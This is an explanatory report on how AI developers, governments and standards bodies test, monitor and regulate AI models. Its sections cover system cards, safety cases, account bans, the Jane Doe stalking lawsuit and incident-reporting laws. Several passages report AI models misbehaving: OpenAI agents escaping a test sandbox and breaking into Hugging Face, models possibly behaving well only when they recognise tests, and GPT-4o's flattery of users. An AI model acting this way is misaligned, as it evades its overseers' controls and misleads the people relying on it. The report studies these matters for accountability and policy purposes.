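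Developers often attach conditions to a release. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1, and set its cyber safeguards to block more than usual until it can reduce their false alarms. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos has looser rules on biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gives direct access only to vetted people and organisations. The system card for Opus 5.5 carries the same date as the launch, so most outsiders could examine the evidence only after Anthropic had decided to release the model.

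### Everyday harms in the system cards

The table below compares the seven kinds of harm described earlier with the tests in Anthropic's two September cards. The last column lists subjects without their own section in the contents list of the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which is the longer of the two lists.

| Kind of harm | What Anthropic tests | No section of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis and children | Child safety, suicide and self-harm, disordered eating | Dependence on a chatbot over weeks or months |
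| False statements and bad advice | Factual hallucinations, honesty under pressure, health questions | Advice within a specific product |
| Sexual or defamatory content about real people | Requests that touch on the Usage Policy | Defamation, sexual content about real adults |
| Bias and stereotyping | Political even-handedness, a stereotyping benchmark | Unequal treatment in a real service |
| Privacy and copyright | Conversations about tracking and surveillance | Copyright, leaks of personal data |
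| Misuse by criminals | Harmful requests, malicious coding, influence campaigns, hacking ability | Scams and fraud |
| Actions by agents | Hidden instructions, going beyond the user's permission | None |

The harmful-request tests follow Anthropic's Usage Policy, so they may cover some of the subjects in the last column, such as fraud. Claude produces only text, so it does not generate sexualised pictures as Grok did.

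Anthropic found Opus 5.5 about as safe as Opus 5 on most everyday harms, with comparable results on child safety and mental health. Opus 5.5 responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often, mainly because of questions about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. The company's summary measures the model against its predecessor, so a parent who reads that results were "comparable" learns little about how often either model fails.

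In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the section covering most of the everyday harms takes up 18 of about 210 pages. Child safety gets about two pages and mental health about four, while the section on the model's own welfare gets 27. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but the safety framework has the same emphasis. A bad result on suicide or child safety would not cross any of its thresholds, so the framework would not require Anthropic to delay a model, though Anthropic could still choose to.

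OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice, has a similar focus. It covers areas such as cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies and noted that new legislation increasingly relies on such documents to hold developers to account. Laws that rely on these frameworks may therefore have the same gap.

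### Safety cases and OpenAI's three stages

A safety case explains why a company thinks a model is safe enough, which test results alone do not. It is a structured argument with a main claim, the smaller claims it depends on and the evidence for each. The pharmacy's main claim might be that its assistant will never send a customer a dangerous dose. That could rest on two smaller claims, that software compares every dose with a dosing table and that the table covers every medicine the pharmacy sells. An inspector who finds a medicine missing from the table then knows that the main claim fails because the second smaller claim is false.

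OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI describes full safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already use, as an aspiration. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as in those industries will be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

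Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) largely follows this form. Its section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, makes eight numbered claims. The third is that severe misalignment that affects everything a model does and that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it. Two are that experience with earlier models and the company's tests of the current ones each indicate that such misalignment is unlikely. The other two are that experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how Anthropic actually trained the models each indicate that it is "somewhat unlikely".

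Each of the four supporting claims is weaker than the main one, so the argument depends on combining them. That is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine both the current results and Anthropic's experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

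In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by staff and public release. The company now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Once staff begin to use a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. For public release, it adds safeguards against large-scale misuse.

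The earlier reviews matter because models can now do damage before the public has access to them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in the company's own cybersecurity tests, with reduced safeguards. A review just before public release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. OpenAI later paused its most advanced training for eleven days after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic's risk report also describes a review before staff use a model.

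### The UK's test of two OpenAI models

OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines such a model as one that can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company's framework requires safeguards for such models during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

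The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, then carried out its own test. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute built in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the small, weakly defended network in an earlier simulation, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The models had to compromise the network without human help.

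GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The median cost was $168.

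Twelve runs are few, but they are enough to show that the model usually succeeds on this network. A model with a 78% chance of success in each run would succeed in all 12 only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), and one that usually failed would almost never do so.

The test network differed from real networks in important ways. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching for intruders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test therefore supports OpenAI's Critical rating but does not measure how much a customer could do with the public version, which depends largely on the safeguards. The institute published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

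### Government access in the United States

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement, but an October 2026 article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls the result a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*).

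The case for that view rests on what officials did that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card* identifies them as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. No rule requires a company to ask permission, but a company that has seen a rival forced to withdraw its best models for nearly three weeks has good reason to share its own model early and accept the conditions.

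The arrangement lacks features that a licensing law would normally have, such as published criteria and a way to appeal. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*), so outsiders cannot tell what officials test or which result would lead them to object. "Licensing" is a fair name for the pressure on companies, although two episodes are weak evidence of how the government will treat the next model.

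### Testing an application

A deployer such as the pharmacy chain needs to test its assistant as customers will use it, with the standing instructions, stored documents and filters in place. The developer's system card is a poor substitute because these additions can change how a model behaves. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which harmless extra training, a connection to a document store or a small change to the instructions made models less safe. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in its own app did improve how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests, but a pharmacy that writes its own instructions cannot assume it will get the same improvement.

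In the framework from Goh and colleagues at GovTech Singapore, a government technology agency, an organisation first lists the harms that matter to it. The team's own list covers undesirable content, specialist advice such as medical or legal guidance, and political content. Testers choose from the list according to the product, so they skip the medical-advice tests for a biology tutor, which is supposed to discuss medicine. They then write prompts like those users might try, send them to the finished application as a user would, and have a program judge the answers. The safety score is the share of answers judged safe.

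The agency tried this on two chatbots before their public launch. It wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to make 33,600 more, 21 from each. A chatbot that scored 98% on all 35,200 prompts would still give 704 unsafe answers. The team reports that the tests revealed problems early enough for developers to fix them, but its account of the pilot does not give scores before and after the fixes.

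The evaluators looked for refusals, which Goh and colleagues recommend as a practical sign of safety when an application should avoid a subject. For example, they say a refund chatbot should decline to discuss self-harm, even if its answer would have been safe and sympathetic. Such a refusal protects the organisation more than a user in crisis, as did the medical filters that Li and colleagues tested. Looking for refusals is also a poor way to test a pharmacy's AI assistant, which is there to answer questions about doses. Its testers need to check whether the dose is right.

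Goh and colleagues suggest using the first results as a baseline and reading the failures to decide which are tolerable. They do not set a pass mark, and they argue that a poor score need not rule out release, because measures such as a login requirement can make attacks less likely. They also warn that the score does not measure usefulness, so an assistant that refused every question could get full marks.

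### Why published bias tests go unused

Deployers could test for bias with one of many published measures. Anthropic reports results on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which describes a scene with people from different social groups and asks a question about them. Some descriptions do not contain the answer, and a model shows bias if it then picks the person who fits the stereotype instead of replying that it cannot tell.

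People who evaluate real products often find published measures of representational harms unusable. These harms occur when a system demeans a social group, shows it in a worse light than others or ignores its existence. In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 evaluators between June and August 2024. Most worked at large technology companies and AI startups, and their systems included search engines, chatbots and content moderation tools. The participants knew of many published measures, but at most two of them had used any given measure. Five had been unable to use any, because none was useful enough for their purpose.

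Many participants doubted that the tests measured what they were supposed to. One examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of the samples merely contained words about gender. Half the participants were uncomfortable using any public dataset, since the answers may have been in a model's training data.

All 12 had rejected tests that were too general for their product, and ten had built their own, often from company data. A pharmacy would face the same problem, because a benchmark of stereotypes about race or sex will not show whether its assistant takes a woman's questions about pain less seriously than a man's. Testers could send the assistant the same question many times, changing only the patient's sex, and compare the advice.

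Even a sound test may not help a team decide what to do. One participant said "you end up with a number" and must then work out when it becomes a problem. Some participants gave low priority to measuring harms that they had no clear way to reduce. Others could not send customers' data to an outside tool, lacked a licence for the dataset or had no time to look for one. One company wanted about 30 test cases that must never fail, as in ordinary software testing, but had no obvious way to pick them from a benchmark of thousands. Four participants said they had little incentive to measure these harms, especially compared with other harms.

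Harvey and colleagues' sample probably over-represents people who had trouble. They emailed 73 practitioners they did not know and got one interview, and they warn against using the study to estimate how common each problem is. But home-made tests are a problem even if only some companies rely on them, because a customer or regulator cannot compare two products that their makers tested in different ways.

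### Who chooses the tests?

Critics object that developers design their own safety tests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, argues that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough, while outside researchers usually get involved after something has gone wrong. It proposes that government agencies set hazard levels and that independent examiners work inside the companies, an approach modeled on bank and nuclear supervision.

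Developers can reply that outsiders now see much more than they did. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols provide for a secure workspace on site, discussions with employees, a procedure for disputes, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. This is much more access than ten days with a finished model, and it allows outsiders to examine risks that depend on a company's internal systems, an advantage noted in research listed on the page for GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*.

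The reply is convincing on access but less so on independence. OpenAI picked the four assessors, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary. Britain's AI Security Institute has more distance from the companies, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to impose requirements on them. An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation has reason to avoid conflict with that company, even if its staff are scrupulous.

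Some developers now want testing to be compulsory. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, alongside internal evaluation and independent assessment. But the government tests would address "the most consequential risks", and most of the outside testing described above concerns hacking, weapons, AI research or loss of control. Under such a law, the developer and the pharmacy would probably still choose how to test for a wrong dose.

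## What do companies do when harm appears after release?

After release, a developer can monitor how people use a model, suspend those who misuse it and withdraw a version that misbehaves. These measures work better for harms that are easy to detect. When the pharmacy's assistant gives a father the wrong dose, nothing in the conversation looks like abuse, and the companies will probably learn of the error only if he complains. Someone who plans an attack in a chat leaves a much clearer record, and most of the procedures below are designed for such users.

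### From flag to ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the usual steps. Automated systems scan conversations and flag possible violations. Trained staff then review the flagged material alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or ban the user. After a ban, OpenAI may close the user's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal.

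Human review is a bottleneck. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that had to search millions of messages and could not keep up.

Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals. In the second half of 2025, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic bans can hit teams APIs and billing separately*. Appeals amounted to about 3.6% of bans, and about 3.3% of appeals succeeded. For the first half of the year, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals. The low success rate could mean that the bans were nearly always right, or that reviewers rarely changed their minds. The totals are a poor measure of dangerous use because Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries.

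When the fault lies in the model, a company can return to an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began rolling the update back on 28 April and acknowledged in *Expanding on sycophancy* that it had not caught the problem before launch. A rollback reaches every user, but the earlier version may have a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. It also uses AI judges to look for faults in ChatGPT's replies across millions of conversations, and reports that the judges find some faults that users do not seem to notice.

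### What OpenAI's figures cover

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company did not disclose which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including any particular statistic.

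Governments sent OpenAI 146 requests for the content of users' data, 620 for other information and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI's referrals in one quarter outnumber the requests for content over those six months, but not government requests as a whole. In the same half-year, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material, but largely lets companies decide whether to report threats of violence.

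OpenAI's separate reports on malicious use describe individual cases. In the February 2026 edition, the company announced bans on romance scammers, influence operations and accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, according to NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026). ChatGPT refused to help one user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Such cases can help other companies recognise a scheme, but they don't show how much misuse OpenAI fails to detect.

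### The stalking case

A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI identified her stalker as dangerous and then restored his account. Her lawyers, Edelson PC, filed the complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), in San Francisco on 9 April. They did not have the man's chat logs, so they relied largely on material he had sent her, including his emails with OpenAI.

The man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, had used GPT-4o heavily for months and believed he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea. In July 2025, more than two months after the rollback, Doe urged him to see a mental health professional. He replied that ChatGPT scored him "a level 10 in sanity". He also used ChatGPT to write dozens of mock psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. The complaint gives this sequence of events:

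| Date | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI's automated system flags the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and OpenAI deactivates it. The man appeals, and OpenAI rejects the appeal the same day. |
| 29 August | OpenAI restores the account and apologises for deactivating it. |
| About 31 August | He sends OpenAI's safety team a link to a report that names Doe, and later writes of "a matter of life or death". The team treats his emails as a login problem. |
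| 13 November | Doe reports him and asks for a permanent ban. OpenAI's support desk replies the next day that her report is "extremely serious and troubling". She hears nothing more. |
| 31 December | He uses ChatGPT to encode a threatening message, which he sends to Doe and her family. |
| January 2026 | Police arrest him. Prosecutors charge him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. |

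Doe's lawyers allege that a human reviewer restored the account even though it contained conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". Their evidence is a screenshot that the man sent Doe on about 25 September, four weeks after the review, so the reviewer may never have seen those titles. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), law professor Eugene Volokh suggests that the second title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses. The same theory might also have triggered the weapons flag. If so, the reviewer was right that the man was not planning a mass killing, but missed that he was delusional and fixated on a real woman.

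The allegations about November are more damaging to OpenAI. By then the company had a victim's account of the harassment, the user's name and email address, and its own record of the August ban. Doe had written to both the safety team and the support desk, but only the support desk answered.

OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with its November reply to Doe, unless "the situation" meant the man's release. A court had found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had been too slow to transfer him.

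On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give the man's chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. The order was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. In the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), Doe had also asked the court to order OpenAI to ensure that the man had not created new accounts.

Volokh objects that the man was not a party to the case and so could not defend his right to free speech. OpenAI similarly argued at the hearing that a ban on using ChatGPT for any purpose would be too broad. Both objections concern a court order, but a private company can close an account without raising a First Amendment problem, and OpenAI could have done so in November.

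### When should a company warn somebody?

In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect that person. This can mean warning the potential victim or the police. Doe wants a court to order OpenAI to warn the people identified as targets in the company's records.

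Under its current rule, OpenAI tells the police when a user's chats suggest a credible and imminent danger to other people, even if the user hasn't named a target, method or time. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases.

OpenAI's rule for referring accounts to the police used to be narrower. In June 2025 its systems flagged an account for what one lawsuit calls "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Staff banned the user but found no "credible and imminent planning", so they did not tell the police. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, six of them at a school. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company would refer the same account to the police under its new criteria. The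 killer had also opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the name became public.

OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). Federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff in May 2026, and officers went to check that the woman was safe. She had saved screenshots of his harassment, which gave investigators evidence beyond the chats. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, according to 박's *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (2026).

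The evidence can be much more ambiguous. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of using a chatbot to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He denies guilt and was released with an electronic bracelet after 54 days in custody. His lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's side of the conversation. Investigators in Florida also received only the user's messages. The missing replies could matter a great deal, for example if the chatbot had proposed a scenario or the user had been writing fiction with it.

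As with safety filters, most alarms will be false because real cases are rare. Suppose 700 of 700 million weekly users, or one in a million, are planning serious violence. A detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the other users would produce about 7,000 false alarms, or 91% of all alarms. Human reviewers can remove most of these, but any they miss may send police to an innocent person's home.

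*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, supports a legal duty to report serious threats despite this danger, and proposes that experts screen the cases first. It concedes that such a duty might not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

A company should need less evidence to ban someone than to call the police, since it can reverse a ban. Before calling the police, it should require a credible threat but not a complete plan, because it may be too late by the time a user describes one. Contacting a potential victim directly is riskier, because the company may have only a first name and could frighten the wrong person or reveal the user's private thoughts to a stranger. Police are usually better placed to find the person and check.

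None of those difficulties applied to Doe, who had named herself and her stalker. OpenAI could have reread the August file alongside her report, considered a referral and told her whether it had closed the account, all without disclosing his conversations. Its published policy describes notifying police, parents of teenagers and, in future, a contact chosen by an adult user, but does not mention replying to victims.

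### Who reads the chats?

These measures require people to read private conversations, and companies also have people read them for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies in real conversations, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The contractors do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes indicates where the person may live. OpenAI first runs a filter to remove personal information, but acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes.

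In September 2026, two users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. OpenAI did not answer when reporters asked where it told users that people might read their chats, but it later pointed to a help page. In Europe, removing usernames would probably not excuse a failure to tell users. Constantin cites a 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court that a company must inform people before it passes on their data, even if the recipient cannot identify them.

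OpenAI could answer much of this objection by telling users clearly about human review and letting them choose whether to allow it. Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats, and Anthropic says it uses human review for users who opt in. Safety review cannot be optional, because a person planning an attack would opt out. It needs other limits, such as restricting who can open flagged chats and keeping those chats away from staff who rate replies.

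### Reporting incidents to governments

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from 2027. The EU requires incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it.

| Law | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline |
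|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from a model's loss of control or from tampering with or theft of its weights; catastrophic harm; some cases in which a model deceives its developer | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same incidents as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
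| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers, but nobody was hurt. The incident revealed a gap in California's AI law, SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

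KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's wording is a little more open to argument. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the exclusion applies to evaluations designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover the models' escape from the test environment. The regulator would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI rather than merely exploited a flaw in its software.

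OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, after Hugging Face had detected and stopped it, but told KQED nothing further. KQED points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers to have disclosed such escapes, though others may have had them too. Even a report under SB 53 goes to the state, not the public. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that more work remains.

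The EU's rules would cover the break-in more easily, since the code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. They also cover more everyday harms. A single suicide that a chatbot contributed to could count as a serious incident in the EU, because the AI Act includes deaths that an AI system causes indirectly. The same death would be very hard to fit into any of the categories in California's law, and the Tumbler Ridge killings would probably fall outside them too.

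### Bug bounties and the Cathedral dispute

Outsiders find some flaws before they cause harm. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay people who report security flaws. Its rules specify which systems they may test, what data they must leave alone and when they may publish. The company usually promises not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules, which is known as safe harbour. Researchers need this promise because US law makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not prevent a company from suing.

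In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its bug bounty rules, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards (eSecurity Planet, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems*, 2026).

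The two accounts of the damage can both be true, since salary records can be sensitive even if the model weights were never at risk. The disagreement over the rules is harder to settle, because reaching real records is convincing proof that a flaw is serious, but bounty rules commonly tell researchers to stop before that point. The third-party software adds another problem, because Anthropic can promise not to sue a researcher but cannot promise that its suppliers won't.

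Bounties mostly pay for security flaws, and sometimes for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. A nurse who noticed that a pharmacy's AI assistant confused milligrams with millilitres would usually have no bounty to claim, and the company would have no deadline to respond. The report would usually go into a general inbox, as Doe's did in November.

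## Which industry standards exist, and does anyone have to follow them?

If the pharmacy had adopted ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, it would normally have set up a way for people to report problems with its assistant. The nurse's warning about milligrams might then have reached someone whose job was to fix the problem. No law required the pharmacy to adopt the standard, and most AI standards are also voluntary.

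The standards also differ widely in purpose. Some describe how to run an organisation, while others list software weaknesses, score a model's answers or commit companies to particular conduct.

| Standard | Who wrote it | What a company does | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | A US government agency | Assigns responsibility for risks, then finds, tests and reduces them | Nobody |
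| ISO/IEC 42001 | Two international standards bodies | Runs a documented system for managing AI | Outside auditors, if the company wants a certificate |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications | Volunteer security specialists | Looks for ten common weaknesses and fixes them | The company, or testers it hires |
| AILuminate | MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium | Submits a model to a hidden test | MLCommons |
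| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 13 independent experts | Documents its models, follows copyright rules and manages severe risks | The EU's AI Office |
| Paris Call | Governments and AI companies, led by France | Promises shutdown mechanisms, some outside testing and shared alerts | Nobody |
| Humanist AI Code of Conduct (draft) | Microsoft | Would build models that put human control first | Microsoft |

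### Processes, weaknesses and test scores

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides the work of managing risk into four functions. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible, "map" means working out who could get hurt in a particular use, "measure" means testing for that harm, and "manage" means deciding what to fix and fixing it. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists 12 risks and just over 200 suggested actions. One of the risks is "confabulation", NIST's word for hallucination, and one of the actions is to compare a system's answers with known correct ones. NIST does not certify anyone, so a company can claim to follow the framework after doing very little.

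ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is stricter because a company can fail an audit. The company must write an AI policy, assess how its systems could affect people, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as testing, monitoring and suppliers, and the company must justify any it leaves out. A certificate usually lasts three years, with an audit each year. It covers only the systems and activities the company chose to include, so a buyer needs to check that it covers the product on offer.

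The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) writes for people who build software. Its 2025 list for LLM applications begins with prompt injection and includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools or permissions than its job requires. That entry covers a gap in Uber's guardrail, which checks only messages. OWASP has since published a separate list for agents.

MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark tests what a model writes. Its first full version, released in December 2024, sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 categories, including violent crime, self-harm, defamation and specialist advice. Other models judge the replies. A chatbot earns the top grade, "Excellent", if fewer than 0.1% of its replies (fewer than 12) break the rules. "Good" is much weaker than it sounds, because a chatbot can earn it with up to 50% more bad replies than a reference model. Hiding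 the prompts makes it harder for developers to train for the test. But each prompt is a single message, so the test misses harm that builds up over months.

### A refund policy that does not exist

Suppose the pharmacy's support chatbot tells a customer that she can return a blood-pressure monitor within 90 days. The real limit is 30 days, and the pharmacy refuses her a refund on day 60.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, before launch the pharmacy would have assessed how wrong answers could affect customers, set conditions for release and kept records of its tests. After launch it would have monitored the chatbot and given customers a way to complain. Once it learned of the error, it would have had to look for the cause, deal with the consequences and check that its fix worked. An auditor could ask for evidence of each step. The standard does not set a maximum error rate, so the pharmacy could probably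 have kept its certificate if managers had decided that one wrong answer in 50 was acceptable and recorded their reasons.

OWASP's entry on misinformation is more practical. It recommends drawing answers from trusted documents, checking important output automatically or by hand, and telling users about the system's limits. If the pharmacy followed this advice, its chatbot would look up the current returns page before answering, and a short program would compare the number of days in the answer with the number on the page. These two measures would probably have prevented the mistake, but OWASP has no auditors to check whether the pharmacy took them. Its advice also does little for customers the chatbot has already misled, whereas the ISO procedure should lead the pharmacy to look for them.

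AILuminate would not have detected the error because none of its 12 categories covers misstated returns policies. A chatbot could therefore get the top grade even if it regularly invented refund terms.

### The EU code of practice

The EU code applies to companies that develop general-purpose models, and it comes closer to law than the other standards. According to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the 13 experts who wrote it took input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics and rightsholders. The AI Act sets the legal duties, and the code describes one way to meet them. It has three chapters:

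- Transparency. The company fills in a form describing the model and how it was trained, and keeps it up to date. It gives the relevant parts to the AI Office on request and to businesses that build on the model.
- Copyright. The company adopts a copyright policy, obeys websites' machine-readable instructions not to collect their content, takes steps to stop the model reproducing protected works, and accepts complaints from rightsholders.
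- Safety and security. The company writes a safety framework, assesses severe risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report on the model when it releases it. It also reports serious incidents.

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first two chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models and correspond to Article 53 of the Act. The safety chapter corresponds to Article 55, which covers only the few models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

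Every company that follows the safety chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other large-scale risks, such as threats to public health. A fault that caused millions of people to get wrong doses might qualify, but a faulty assistant at one pharmacy would not. The chapter therefore emphasizes much the same risks as the companies' own safety frameworks.

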